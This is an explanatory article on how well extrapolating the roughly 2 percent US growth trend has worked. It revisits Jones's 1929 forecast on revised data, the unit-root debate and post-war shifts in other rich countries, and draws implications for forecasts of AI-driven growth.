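# The two percent trend: how well extrapolating long-run growth has worked, and what it implies for AI forecasts

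## The two percent trend and how it is measured

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP per person is that total, corrected for inflation, divided by the population. In the United States it has grown by about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts it at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars, a nearly 17-fold rise. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, growth over this period is close to a straight line. The largest drop came in the Great Depression, when GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 the economy had passed its earlier peak.

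The trend has continued since Jones plotted it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the official US accounts, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes them in its FRED database. Three FRED tables, *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026), *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025) and *Population* (2026), together give GDP per person of about $69,750 in 2025, in 2017 dollars, compared with $57,140 in 2014. That is growth of 1.8 percent a year and brings the total rise since 1870 to roughly 20-fold. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026), also put growth over the previous year at 1.8 percent.

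Investors and economists now cite this record in arguments about artificial intelligence. In a Reuters column carried by Zawya, Mike Dolan reported the view of strategists at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, that lifting the United States off its 2 percent trend would be "a tall order" for AI, though conceivable, because steam, electricity and digital technology did not do it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also starts from 150 years of stable growth but still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up. Both positions depend on how much weight to give trend extrapolation, which means forecasting that the average past growth rate will continue, so it matters when this method has worked, when it has failed, and why.

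### Taking out prices

GDP per capita rose 105-fold before correction for inflation, from $858 in 1929 to $90,012 in 2025 (FRED, *Gross domestic product per capita*, 2026). The corrected figure rose about 7-fold over the same years. Higher prices account for the remaining factor of almost 15.

To remove it, statisticians value the output of different years at the same prices. The choice of prices matters because people buy more of whatever has become cheap. Modern computers valued at 1970s prices, for example, would outweigh everything else in the economy. The Bureau therefore calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring years using the prices of both, multiplies the yearly steps together into a chain, and scales the result to the dollars of one reference year. Moving the reference year from 2009 to 2017 raises all the dollar levels but barely changes the growth rates. This is mostly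 why the 2014 figure is a little over $50,000 on Jones's chart and $57,140 in newer tables.

### Compound growth and the logarithmic chart

Growth compounds, since each year's 2 percent applies to a base that already contains all the earlier growth. If GDP per person starts at y₀ and grows at a rate g, then after t years it is

y(t) = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

The time it takes to double is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent that comes to 35 years. Differences in the rate that look trivial in any one year become very large over a century:

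| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 100 years | GDP per person in 2125, from $69,750 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 years | 4.4 | $309,000 |
| 2.0% | 35 years | 7.2 | $505,000 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 11.8 | $824,000 |

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes used compound growth to forecast that living standards in the advancing countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. If GDP per person grew 10 percent a year, as in some AI forecasts, it would double about every seven years.

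On an ordinary chart, steady growth of this kind looks like a curve that keeps getting steeper. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from $2,000 to $4,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log y(t) = log y₀ + t × log(1 + g)

which is a straight line in t, with a slope that depends only on the growth rate. This makes it easy to tell two kinds of change apart. Suppose an invention makes the economy permanently 10 percent richer and does nothing else. The line moves up and then carries on at its old slope, and economists call this a level effect. If the invention permanently raises the growth rate, the line bends, and they call that a growth effect. A trend break is a lasting bend of this sort, upwards or downwards, as opposed to a temporary departure from the line.

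Jones's chart makes growth look somewhat steadier than it was. Its vertical axis spans five doublings, so a 10 percent shortfall, equal to about five years of normal growth, takes up only about 3 percent of the chart's height and is easy to miss.

### How stable is stable?

Jones gives average growth rates for a series of overlapping periods. The doubling times in the last column follow from the rates.

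| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03% | 34 years |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76% | 40 years |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23% | 31 years |
| 1900–1950 | 2.06% | 34 years |
| 1950–2007 | 2.16% | 32 years |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50% | 28 years |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82% | 38 years |
| 1995–2007 | 2.13% | 33 years |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55% | 28 years |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72% | 41 years |

Average growth is almost identical across periods if the record is split at 1900 and 1950, but if it is split at 1929, growth is nearly half a percentage point faster in the later period. Jones warns against concluding from this that growth is accelerating, because it has not risen steadily since 1950. Growth was fast until 1973, then slowed, then picked up temporarily in the late 1990s.

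The dates he chose for the 1929 split run from one business-cycle peak to another, and the choice affects the result. Growth from the 1929 peak to 2007 was a little over 2.2 percent a year. Starting instead at the bottom of the Depression in 1933 raises the figure to 2.8 percent, because the recovery then counts as growth. The choice of dates also affects recent figures. Growth was 1.8 percent a year from 2014 to 2025, but only 1.3 percent from the 2007 peak to 2025, which includes the Great Recession of 2008–09.

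Growth is fairly stable when averaged over fifty years or more, but single decades vary much more than the table suggests. Dividing real GDP by population in the FRED tables gives growth of about a quarter of a percent a year from 1929 to 1939 and 4.2 percent from 1939 to 1949. Decades outside the Depression and the war differ less, but growth was still 3.1 percent a year from 1959 to 1969 and 0.9 percent from 1999 to 2009. Ten years after a 1959 forecast of 2 percent annual growth, GDP per person would have been 11 percent above the forecast. Ten years after the same forecast in 1999, it would have been 10 percent below.

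### Why the United States, and which growth rate

Jones uses the American series to measure growth at the frontier, meaning in the richest countries of a given period. For the last century or so, the United States has usually been the proxy for them. A country behind the frontier can grow by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, as Japan did after the Second World War and China did after 1978, when both gained rapidly on the United States. Their growth rates are therefore weak evidence of how fast an economy at the frontier can grow.

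News reports mostly give the growth rate of total GDP, which has averaged 3.1 percent a year since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Subtracting population growth, which was 1.1 percent a year over roughly the same period, leaves the 2 percent trend in GDP per person. Quarterly headlines are even further from the trend, and they give one quarter's growth in total output as if it continued for a year. In November 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The revision adds only about 0.2 points to growth over the whole year, so GDP per person was still rising at about 2 percent.

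Another measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. GDP per person equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person, which also changes over time. The average American worker put in 1,909 hours in 1950 and 1,704 in 2011, while many more women took paid jobs. As a result, the two measures can grow at quite different rates over the same years. Chad Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate in the boom of 1995–2004. GDP per person slowed much less, from 2.3 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.65 percent in 2009–2019, partly because people who had lost jobs in the recession went back to work. A forecast of either measure therefore needs to be scored against that same measure.

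### Growth accounting

Economists split growth into its sources with a method called growth accounting. It begins with a formula for how inputs produce output. Jones uses

Y = A × M × K^α × H^(1−α)

Here Y is output and K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings. H is human capital, measured as hours of work adjusted for education and other differences in skill. The exponent α is the weight of capital, usually approximated by capital's share of income, which was about 34 percent from 1948 to 2000. A is the stock of ideas, and M is anything else that affects how well an economy turns inputs into output. The product A × M is total factor productivity (TFP). Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they measure output, capital and labour, and attribute to TFP whatever growth they cannot explain with more capital, more hours or better-educated workers.

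A difficulty is that some of the growth in capital is itself a consequence of TFP growth, since a more productive economy can afford more machines. To give TFP the credit for those machines, Jones divides both sides by Y^α, solves for Y, and then divides by total hours worked, L:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × (H/L) × Z, where Z = (A × M)^(1/(1−α))

When factors are multiplied, their growth rates add, so growth in output per hour is the sum of a contribution from capital relative to output, a contribution from the skills behind each hour of work, and growth in Z.

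Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. This is faster than growth in GDP per person, partly because the figure excludes government, where statisticians assume almost no productivity growth. Capital contributed 0.1 percentage points, changes in the makeup of the workforce 0.3, and TFP 2.0, or 80 percent of the total. Those 2.0 points correspond to about 1.3 under the more common definition of TFP, A × M, which leaves out the exponent in Z. TFP figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

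So most of the trend is a residual, and the residual includes more than invention. Part of it comes from better use of talent as barriers to entering occupations fell. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2008. Jones cites an estimate from his work with Chang-Tai Hsieh, Erik Hurst and Peter Klenow that better use of talent across occupations accounts for 15 to 20 percent of the growth in output per worker between those years. This source of growth runs out once the barriers are gone, so something else has to replace it if 2 percent growth is to continue.

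### The years before 1929

Official annual figures begin in 1929. For earlier years, Jones used growth rates from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, scaled to match the level of the official series. Maddison's successors maintain his data as the Maddison Project Database. It draws on many researchers' estimates for individual countries, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025). These estimates are reconstructed from surviving records, such as censuses, and have wider margins of error than modern accounts.

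Such errors would probably have little effect on the long-run average. If the true figure for 1870 were 10 percent higher than the estimate, growth from 1870 to 2007 would fall by only 0.07 percentage points a year, though growth from 1870 to 1929 would fall from 1.76 to about 1.6 percent a year. The apparent acceleration after 1929 is more sensitive to such errors, but it would vanish only if the true 1870 figure were about a quarter lower than Maddison's, which would be a very large error. Extending the series back before the nineteenth century would lower the average, since growth then was close to zero.

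### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly counts things that have a price. It leaves out leisure and unpaid work at home. American men did 4 hours of this work a week in 1900 and more than 16 in 2005. Web searches and online encyclopedias are free to use, so GDP also leaves out most of their value to users. New products are harder to account for because a price index compares the cost of the same item in two years, and an antibiotic had no price in the year before its discovery. The accounts can include later falls in its price, but they leave out most of the gain from its introduction.

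Health is probably the largest omission from GDP. American life expectancy has risen by around 1.8 years per decade since 1950, but GDP counts only spending on medicine, not the value of the extra years. The economist Timothy Taylor, at Conversable Economist (2026), suggests that health gains from AI-assisted research could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on economic growth. If so, AI could transform people's lives even if GDP growth stayed on its trend.

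GDP per person is also an average, so it doesn't show changes in how growth is distributed. Jones estimates that growth for the bottom 99.9 percent of Americans fell from 2.3 percent a year in 1950–1980 to 1.8 percent in 1980–2007, while growth for the top 0.1 percent rose from 0.7 percent to almost 6.9 percent.

These omissions make GDP a worse measure of welfare, but they could hide a break in the trend only if the missed growth was much larger in some periods than in others. If the accounts had missed half a point of growth every year since 1870, true growth would be about 2.5 percent and just as steady. The missed growth could have varied that much, but earlier periods had large uncounted gains too. Electric light, clean water and antibiotics all did far more for people than their market prices suggest.

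## The 1929 trend line extended to the present

The best-known evidence for extrapolating American growth is a hypothetical forecast in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995). In it, an economist in 1929 fits a straight line to the logarithm of GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The line overshoots actual GDP per person in 1987 by only about 5 percent, or a little under three years of normal growth. GDP per person grew by an average of 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987.

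Jones got the idea from David Weil, who credited Lawrence Summers, and used it against theories in which policy or research can permanently raise the growth rate. He argued that either nothing that happened to the United States after 1880 had a large and lasting effect on growth, or the effects cancelled out. But the close fit depends heavily on the data he had. The same forecast misses by a wide margin on later data, and in the opposite direction.

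### Four tests for a change in growth

Jones also ran four statistical tests on annual growth rates from 1880 to 1987:

- He checked whether growth drifted up or down over time. It rose by 0.013 percentage points per decade, which is indistinguishable from zero.
- He ran an augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which measures how long an unusual growth rate lasts. About a quarter of any departure from the average carried over into the next year. The test statistic was −7.98, and anything below about −3.5 is strong evidence against permanent shifts.
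- He searched for a single jump in average growth at any date between 1896 and 1970. The best candidate was a rise of 1.6 points in 1933, but the statistic was 2.14, far short of the 6.17 needed for even weak significance.
- He compared average growth in 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, leaving out the Depression and the war. The later period was faster by 0.096 points.

The last estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88 points. The upper end would mean that growth had doubled, from 1.8 to 3.7 percent a year, which over 58 years would make the country almost three times as rich as it would have been at 1.8 percent. The interval is wide because growth swings by several points from year to year, so even fifty years of data give only a rough average. The test for drift is also imprecise. Its interval includes a rise of 0.28 points per decade, or about 3 points over the whole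 period. Jones acknowledged this imprecision. His tests did not detect a change in growth, but they could easily have missed a large one.

### The forecast on revised data

Jones took his figures from books that Maddison published in 1982 and 1989. He later repeated the comparison on newer data, first in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002), where he called a constant trend "only an approximation", and again in 2015. The periods differ somewhat, but the gap between earlier and later growth widens each time:

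| Calculation | Earlier growth | Later growth | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 1995 | 1.81% (1880–1929) | 1.75% (1929–1987) | −0.06 |
| Jones, 2002 | 1.75% (1870–1929) | 1.95% (1950–1994) | +0.20 |
| Jones, 2015 | 1.76% (1870–1929) | 2.23% (1929–2007) | +0.47 |

Suppose the economist in 1929 had started from that year's level and assumed growth of 1.76 percent for the next 78 years. The ratio of actual to forecast GDP per person in 2007 would be

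(1.0223 / 1.0176)^78 ≈ 1.43

so the country was 43 percent richer than the forecast. Growth since 2007 has been slower than 1.76 percent, which has narrowed the gap. By 2025 GDP per person was about seven times its 1929 level, while the forecast allowed for a 5.3-fold rise. The shortfall is still about a third.

This calculation starts from the actual level in 1929, whereas Jones fitted a line to all the years from 1880. Repeating his method requires annual figures. MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?* links the official accounts from 1929 to a series for earlier years by Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson. The calculations below use its edition in 2000 dollars:

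1. GDP per person was $3,379 in 1880 and $7,105 in 1929. Take the logarithm of each year's figure.
2. Fit a line by least squares, which minimises the squared distances between the line and the data. Its slope is 0.0124, or growth of 1.25 percent a year, and it passes through about $6,710 in 1929.
3. Extend the line by 58 years: $6,710 × e^(0.0124 × 58) ≈ $13,800.
4. Compare this with the actual figure for 1987, which was $26,725.

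Actual GDP per person was 94 percent above the forecast. Other reasonable choices give smaller misses, though none comes close to 5 percent:

| Method | Growth rate | Forecast for 1987 | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to 1880–1929 | 1.25% | $13,800 | 94% |
| Line fitted to 1870–1929 | 1.54% | $17,200 | 56% |
| 1929 level, average growth since 1880 | 1.53% | $17,100 | 56% |
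| 1929 level, average growth since 1870 | 1.78% | $19,800 | 35% |

The starting year matters because, on these estimates, GDP per person grew 3 percent a year in the 1870s, and a line that begins in 1880 leaves out that decade. Fitting a line also gives a lower rate than comparing the end years, since 1880 lay below the fitted line and 1929, a boom year, lay above it.

A little under half of the swing from a 5 percent overshoot to a 94 percent undershoot comes from faster measured growth after 1929, and the rest comes from a flatter trend line up to 1929. Measured growth is faster largely because statisticians changed how they correct for inflation. Maddison's figures valued output at the prices of a fixed year. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, explain that recent prices understate growth in earlier decades because they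 give too little weight to goods that have since become cheap. Prices from before the period overstate it. Sutch, in *National Income and Product Accounts*, reports that growth from 1997 to 1998 was 4.5 percent at 1995 prices and 6.5 percent at 1990 prices.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Survey of Current Business* (1997) raised its estimate of growth in total real GDP for 1929–58 from 2.8 to 3.4 percent a year, mostly because it extended chained prices back to 1929. Compounded over 29 years, the revision makes output in 1958 about 18 percent higher relative to 1929. That is roughly half of the extra growth after 1929 in the newer series compared with the one Jones used.

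### The path through the Depression and the war

Output was far from any smooth line between 1929 and the late 1940s. The table compares actual GDP per person, in 2000 dollars, with a line that starts at the 1929 level and rises by 1.76 percent a year.

| Year | Line | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | $7,105 | $7,105 | 0% |
| 1933 | $7,619 | $5,061 | −34% |
| 1939 | $8,459 | $7,264 | −14% |
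| 1944 | $9,230 | $13,594 | +47% |
| 1947 | $9,726 | $10,976 | +13% |
| 1973 | $15,309 | $20,541 | +34% |
| 1987 | $19,545 | $26,725 | +37% |
| 2006 | $27,227 | $37,807 | +39% |

GDP per person fell by 29 percent from 1929 to 1933. Jones gives a fall of nearly 20 percent, which is too low for the official figures that he and MeasuringWorth both use for this period. GDP per person passed its 1929 peak in 1939, but it was still 14 percent below the trend line, which had kept rising for those ten years.

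Most of the catching up to the trend line happened before the United States entered the war, which is often credited with ending the Depression. GDP per person grew by almost 9 percent a year from 1933 to 1937, and by 1940 the gap had shrunk from 34 percent to 9 percent. Output crossed the line in 1941.

War production then raised output far above the trend line. GDP per person fell by 19 percent between 1944 and 1947 as the country demobilised, though the measured size of such a fall depends on how statisticians value weapons. Landefeld and Parker note that the old fixed-price figures exaggerated the post-war drop because they valued military equipment at prices from a much later period, when it was relatively expensive.

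After the war, output stayed above the 1929 trend line, by 13 percent in 1947 and by more in 1973. In Jones's original data, growth after 1929 was slow enough to bring output back to the line by 1987. The revised figures instead show a full recovery from the Depression, followed by several decades of faster growth than before 1929.

### A fixed line or a random walk

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether output returns to a fixed trend line after a shock. The two main models differ on this point, but both assume that growth has a constant average, so Jones's four tests cannot distinguish between them.

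In the first model, the logarithm of GDP per person is a straight line plus a temporary deviation:

log y(t) = a + b × t + u(t)

Here u(t) is the gap between output and the line, and it tends to shrink. If a recession lowers output by 10 percent, growth is later faster than average until the economy has made up the loss. In the second model, a random walk with drift, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

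log y(t) = log y(t − 1) + b + e(t)

Here b is average growth and e(t) is that year's shock. After the same recession, the economy grows at its usual rate from the lower level, so the best forecast is that it will always be 10 percent poorer than it would have been.

Glenn Rudebusch recalls in *The Uncertain Unit Root in Real GNP* (1993) that macroeconomists of all schools once took the fixed line for granted. (Gross national product, or GNP, is GDP plus Americans' net income from abroad, which is small relative to GDP.) In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser showed that they could not reject the random walk with data for 1909–70. As Nelson and Murray explain in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP* (1997), if most shocks last, then changes in technology and other real causes probably matter more for recessions than changes in monetary policy, whose effects economists usually expect to fade.

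In 1989 Pierre Perron reached the opposite conclusion with the same data by allowing for one break. Leaving out terms for short-run fluctuations, his test estimates

log y(t) = ρ × log y(t − 1) + α + β × t + δ × S(t) + error

where S(t) is 0 up to 1929 and 1 afterwards. If ρ equals 1, shocks are permanent. If it is less than 1, output moves back towards a line, which may drop to a new level after 1929. Without S(t), an economy that had shifted once to a lower parallel line would look like one that never recovered from any shock, and the test would wrongly favour the random walk. With the break included, Perron rejected the random walk. On his account the Great Crash was the only permanent shock to output in that period.

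Critics objected that Perron had chosen 1929 because he already knew what happened that year. Choosing a break after looking at the data makes it too easy to find one. Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews therefore searched every possible date and required stronger evidence to reject the random walk. They still found the break at 1929 and rejected the random walk for total output, but the evidence was weaker for output per person.

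*The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Ben-David and Papell, 1994) applied the same search to GDP per person from 1870 to 1989. The break again fell in 1929, and the test rejected the random walk at the 1 percent level. The slope changed as well as the level, which is also evidence against a single line through the whole period. This result fits the revised averages better than Jones's exercise does.

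Other economists rejected the random walk without assuming a break in the trend. *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP* (Bradford De Long and Summers, 1988) did so for a century of output per person, although shocks seemed to last longer in the later decades of the data. In *Deterministic vs. Stochastic Trend in U.S. GNP, Yet Again* (1996), Diebold and Senhadji argued that long records can settle whether output returns to its trend line. Output data cover few business cycles, so a slow return is hard to distinguish from no return unless the series is very long.

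Nelson and Murray doubted that the longer record was good enough to test whether output returns to a trend line, and their simulations are the strongest evidence for that doubt. They generated 125-year random walks, in which every ordinary shock was permanent, and added the actual pattern of swings from 1930 to 1945 as a temporary disturbance. A standard test that should wrongly reject a random walk 5 percent of the time did so in 50 to 68 percent of cases, depending on the setup. The Depression and the war could therefore make output look as if it always returns to a line even if it does not.

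They found no good evidence against the random walk in post-war data alone. A fixed line also, oddly, put the economy 8 percent below normal in 1994, when the Federal Reserve was worried about overheating.

Both models may be wrong. *Further Evidence on the Uncertain (Fractional) Unit Root in Real GNP* applies the reverse test to Diebold and Senhadji's data and rejects the fixed line too. One alternative is a model in which shocks fade, but so slowly that they still matter decades later.

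Since 2007, GDP per person has looked more like a random walk, or like growth at a lower rate, than a return to a fixed trend line. If it had kept growing from its 2007 peak at the 1929–2007 average rate, it would have been almost 18 percent higher in 2025 than it was. The shortfall has lasted 18 years, which is a long time if it is temporary.

### How large an error to expect

The random walk implies a range of errors for the 1929 forecast, so we can judge how surprising a 5 percent miss would be. Each year adds a new shock, and none of them fades. If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ, the error after h years has standard deviation σ × √h. After 58 years, that is about 7.6σ.

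The forecaster must also estimate average growth from past data. With n years of data, this raises the standard deviation to

σ × √(h + h²/n)

For h = 58 and n = 49, that is about 11.3 × σ. Nelson and Murray give the standard deviation of annual growth in total GDP, which is close enough to that of growth per person for this purpose. They give two figures for 1870–1929 because historians disagree about how severe the early business cycles were.

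| Data used for σ | σ | Error after 58 years, shocks only | Including uncertain average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929, Balke and Gordon's estimates | 4.8% | 37% | 54% |
| 1870–1929, Christina Romer's estimates | 3.5% | 27% | 39% |
| 1947–1994, official figures | 2.6% | 20% | 29% |

These errors are in logarithms, so 37 percent means that actual output would typically fall between 31 percent below the forecast and 44 percent above it. Based on the estimates for 1870–1929, the chance of an error of 5 percent or less is 7 to 15 percent. Under a random walk, Jones's result would therefore be lucky but not extraordinary.

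On the revised data, a forecast for 1987 that starts from the 1929 level and assumes annual growth of 1.76 percent is too low by 31 log points. A random walk would lead one to expect a miss of about that size, so there is no luck to explain. The miss is harder to reconcile with a single fixed trend line. Before 1930, output strayed from its long-run line with a standard deviation of only about 8 percent, and a gap of that size should not keep growing if the line is fixed. So either shocks to output last or the slope of the line changed.

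### Could anyone have made this forecast in 1929?

Jones's example depends heavily on the "miraculous access" to the figures that he grants his economist. Williamson points out in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that nobody collected or even defined GDP before the 1930s. A reader in 1929 could have found some early attempts to estimate national income. Rhode and Sutch, in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*, describe one by Willford King, who published estimates in 1915 that reached back to 1850. Simon Kuznets did not publish his averages for overlapping decades from 1869 onward until 1946, and the first official report with annual figures from 1929 onward came out in 1947.

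Historians have to estimate the missing annual data. They start from censuses, which are fairly comprehensive but mostly ten years apart, and fill in the years between from narrower records, sometimes by assuming steady growth. Kuznets thought his annual estimates for years before 1889 were too unreliable to publish. Williamson advises against using the reconstructed series for sophisticated time-series analysis, though much of the random-walk debate relies on such analysis. Averages over several decades are more reliable because they depend mainly on the census years.

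A second objection concerns the slope. The undated essay *The 2% per capita growth rule* argues that economists adopted the rule around 1990, after it had already begun to fit. The essay extends trend lines fitted to data from 1947 up to various dates. The line based on data up to 1980 implies an economy about a quarter larger than the actual one when the essay was written, and it was already well above actual output before the 2008 crisis.

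That result depends on beginning in 1947, however. A forecaster who used the whole record from 1870 would have done much better from the middle of the twentieth century onwards:

| Year of forecast | Average growth since 1870 | Forecast for 2006 | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1.78% | $27,600 | 37% higher |
| 1950 | 1.95% | $34,600 | 9% higher |
| 1970 | 2.02% | $38,000 | less than 1% lower |
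| 1990 | 2.05% | $39,400 | 4% lower |

These forecasts use revised data that nobody had at the time, and ending the comparison in 2006 makes them look more accurate. By 2025, the 1970 forecast would have been about a tenth too high. Still, the long-run average growth rate was already close to 2 percent by 1950 and has barely changed since, so the pattern behind the rule was present well before the 1990s.

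A forecaster in 1970 would have found it hard to choose the long-run average over the recent one. Growth had been 2.3 percent a year since 1947, and the forecaster could reasonably have thought that the post-war economy, with its larger government and organised research, had little in common with the economy of 1870. Extending the post-war rate would have given a forecast of about $41,800 for 2006, 11 percent too high.

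## Other rich countries, where growth rates did shift

The American record alone cannot show whether steady growth is typical of rich economies. Jones's 1995 paper, which the 1929 exercise comes from, repeated some of its tests on fourteen other rich countries. All fourteen grew faster after the Second World War than in the first three decades of the century, by an average of 1.8 percentage points a year. The increase for the United States was 0.1 points, in a comparison that starts in 1880. Growth then fell again in several countries. A dagger marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 10 percent level or better.

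| Country | Average growth in 1950–87 minus 1900–29, in points | Change in growth per decade, 1950–88, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +3.99† | −1.82† |
| Austria | +2.97† | −1.10† |
| Germany | +2.24† | −1.53† |
| Italy | +2.17† | −0.95† |
| Australia | +1.83† | −0.10 |
| Finland | +1.82 | −0.36 |
| Belgium | +1.74 | −0.32 |
| United Kingdom | +1.64† | +0.02 |
| France | +1.47 | −0.87† |
| Norway | +1.28 | +0.25 |
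| Sweden | +1.19 | −0.33 |
| Netherlands | +1.00 | −0.75 |
| Denmark | +0.77 | −0.29 |
| Canada | +0.62 | +0.20 |

Only six of the fourteen increases are statistically significant, but the test is as imprecise here as it was for the United States. France's increase of 1.47 percentage points is not significant, yet sustained from 1950 to 1987 it would make a country about 70 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Canada comes closest to the American pattern.

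### Britain and Japan

Britain was the richest large economy for most of the nineteenth century, while Japan was still far behind in 1950. *How Did Japan Catch-up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025) gives revised figures for Japanese GDP per person and expresses them as percentages of the levels elsewhere, which come from Maddison. Dividing the Japanese figures by these percentages gives the levels for Britain, Western Europe and the United States, and the growth rates below are calculated from those levels. The data cover only selected years, so 1874–1909 stands in for the decades before 1914, and 1955–70 for the post-war boom of 1950–73.

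| Period | Britain | Japan | Twelve West European countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1874–1909 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 1909–1955 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 1955–1970 | 2.1% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1990 | 2.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 1990–2008 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Suppose one forecaster in 1909 had extrapolated each country's growth since 1874, and another in 1970 had done the same with growth since 1955. The amounts are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries.

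| Country | Growth rate extended | Forecast for 2008 | Actual | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.8%, from 1909 | $10,200 | $23,700 | 2.3 times as high |
| Japan | 1.1%, from 1909 | $4,200 | $22,800 | 5.5 times as high |
| United States | 2.1%, from 1909 | $38,400 | $31,200 | 19% lower |
| Britain | 2.1%, from 1970 | $23,800 | $23,700 | less than 1% lower |
| Japan | 8.7%, from 1970 | $233,000 | $22,800 | 90% lower |
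| United States | 2.2%, from 1970 | $33,900 | $31,200 | 8% lower |

So extrapolation failed badly for Japan both times. For Britain it failed from 1909 but worked almost perfectly from 1970, partly because of the end date. By 2013 British growth, smoothed to remove short-run swings, was below 1 percent a year for the first time since the First World War, according to *GDP per capita in advanced countries over the 20th century* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2015).

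The early Japanese figures are uncertain. Broadberry and colleagues put GDP per person in 1874 a third higher than Maddison did, which lowers growth up to 1909. On Maddison's figures, that growth was 1.6 percent a year, and output in 2008 was 3.8 times the forecast. Guthmann, who built separate estimates for 1820–2020, finds that the Maddison Project's data overstate growth after 1950 relative to the period before. Some of the post-war acceleration may therefore be measurement error, though the error would have to be enormous to account for Japan's acceleration.

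### Reconstruction and catch-up

Economists usually explain the post-war shifts by reconstruction and catch-up, both of which are temporary.

War destroys buildings and machines but leaves much of a country's knowledge of how to use them. If capital has a weight of one third in production, losing half of it cuts output by about 21 percent and raises the return on an additional machine by about 59 percent. The return stays unusually high until the country has replaced what it lost. Jones adds that the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, made it easier for capital to flow in. On this account, growth should be fast at first and then fade. Austria, Germany, Italy and Japan fit this pattern, with both a significant rise and a significant decline in the table of fourteen countries.

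Countries catch up by copying methods from the frontier. Bergeaud and colleagues attribute the fast growth of Japan and Western Europe between 1950 and 1974 largely to their adoption of American technology and production methods. A country that is catching up grows at the frontier's rate plus the rate at which it closes the gap. Japan's GDP per person rose from 25 percent of America's in 1955 to 65 percent in 1970. In logarithms, it grew 8.4 percent a year, of which 2.1 points matched American growth and 6.2 points came from catching up (the parts differ from the total because of rounding).

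The second part had to end, because at that pace Japan would have caught up with the United States in 1977 and had no richer large economy left to copy. The forecast of $233,000 for 2008 would have made Japan about seven times as rich as the United States. A forecaster in 1970 could have ruled this out by looking at the gap between the two countries instead of Japan's growth rate.

Growth accounting for Japan fits this explanation. Broadberry and colleagues find that output per worker grew 7.5 percent a year from 1955 to 1973, with 4.7 points coming from TFP and 2.8 from more capital per worker. TFP growth then fell to 2.0 percent a year from 1973 to 1990 and 0.4 percent from 1990 to 2007. Catch-up can stop well short of the frontier, however. Japan never reached the American level of GDP per person, with 81 percent of it in 1990 and 73 percent in 2008.

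Neither process could have raised growth much in the United States after 1945, because its factories were intact and it had no richer large economy to imitate. The standard account therefore predicts large swings in growth in damaged or less advanced economies and little change in the most advanced ones. Canada, which was also undamaged, fits this account well. Australia does not, because it escaped serious damage and still had a significant rise in growth.

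Ben-David and Papell raised a more general problem for the reconstruction half of the account. If rebuilding were the whole explanation, growth should have gone back to its old rate once a country regained its old trend line. They therefore extended each country's trend from before its break, found the year in which output caught up with that line, and measured growth from then until 1989:

| Country | Growth on the old trend line | Actual growth after regaining it |
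|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1.91% | 5.64% |
| Sweden | 1.50% | 2.66% |
| United Kingdom | 1.08% | 1.73% |
| United States | 1.69% | 1.90% |
| Canada | 2.39% | 2.34% |

Most countries kept growing much faster than before, including Sweden, which stayed neutral in both wars. In countries where output fell more, growth also increased more afterwards. Ben-David and Papell connect this to the economist Mancur Olson's theory that upheavals break up interest groups that had kept labour and capital in inefficient uses.

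These results are strong evidence that reconstruction alone doesn't explain the faster growth. They are weaker evidence against catch-up, because a country copying more advanced economies can grow past its own old trend line. The data also end in 1989, just before Japanese growth fell sharply. Japan's apparently lasting increase in growth was, at least in large part, a long transition.

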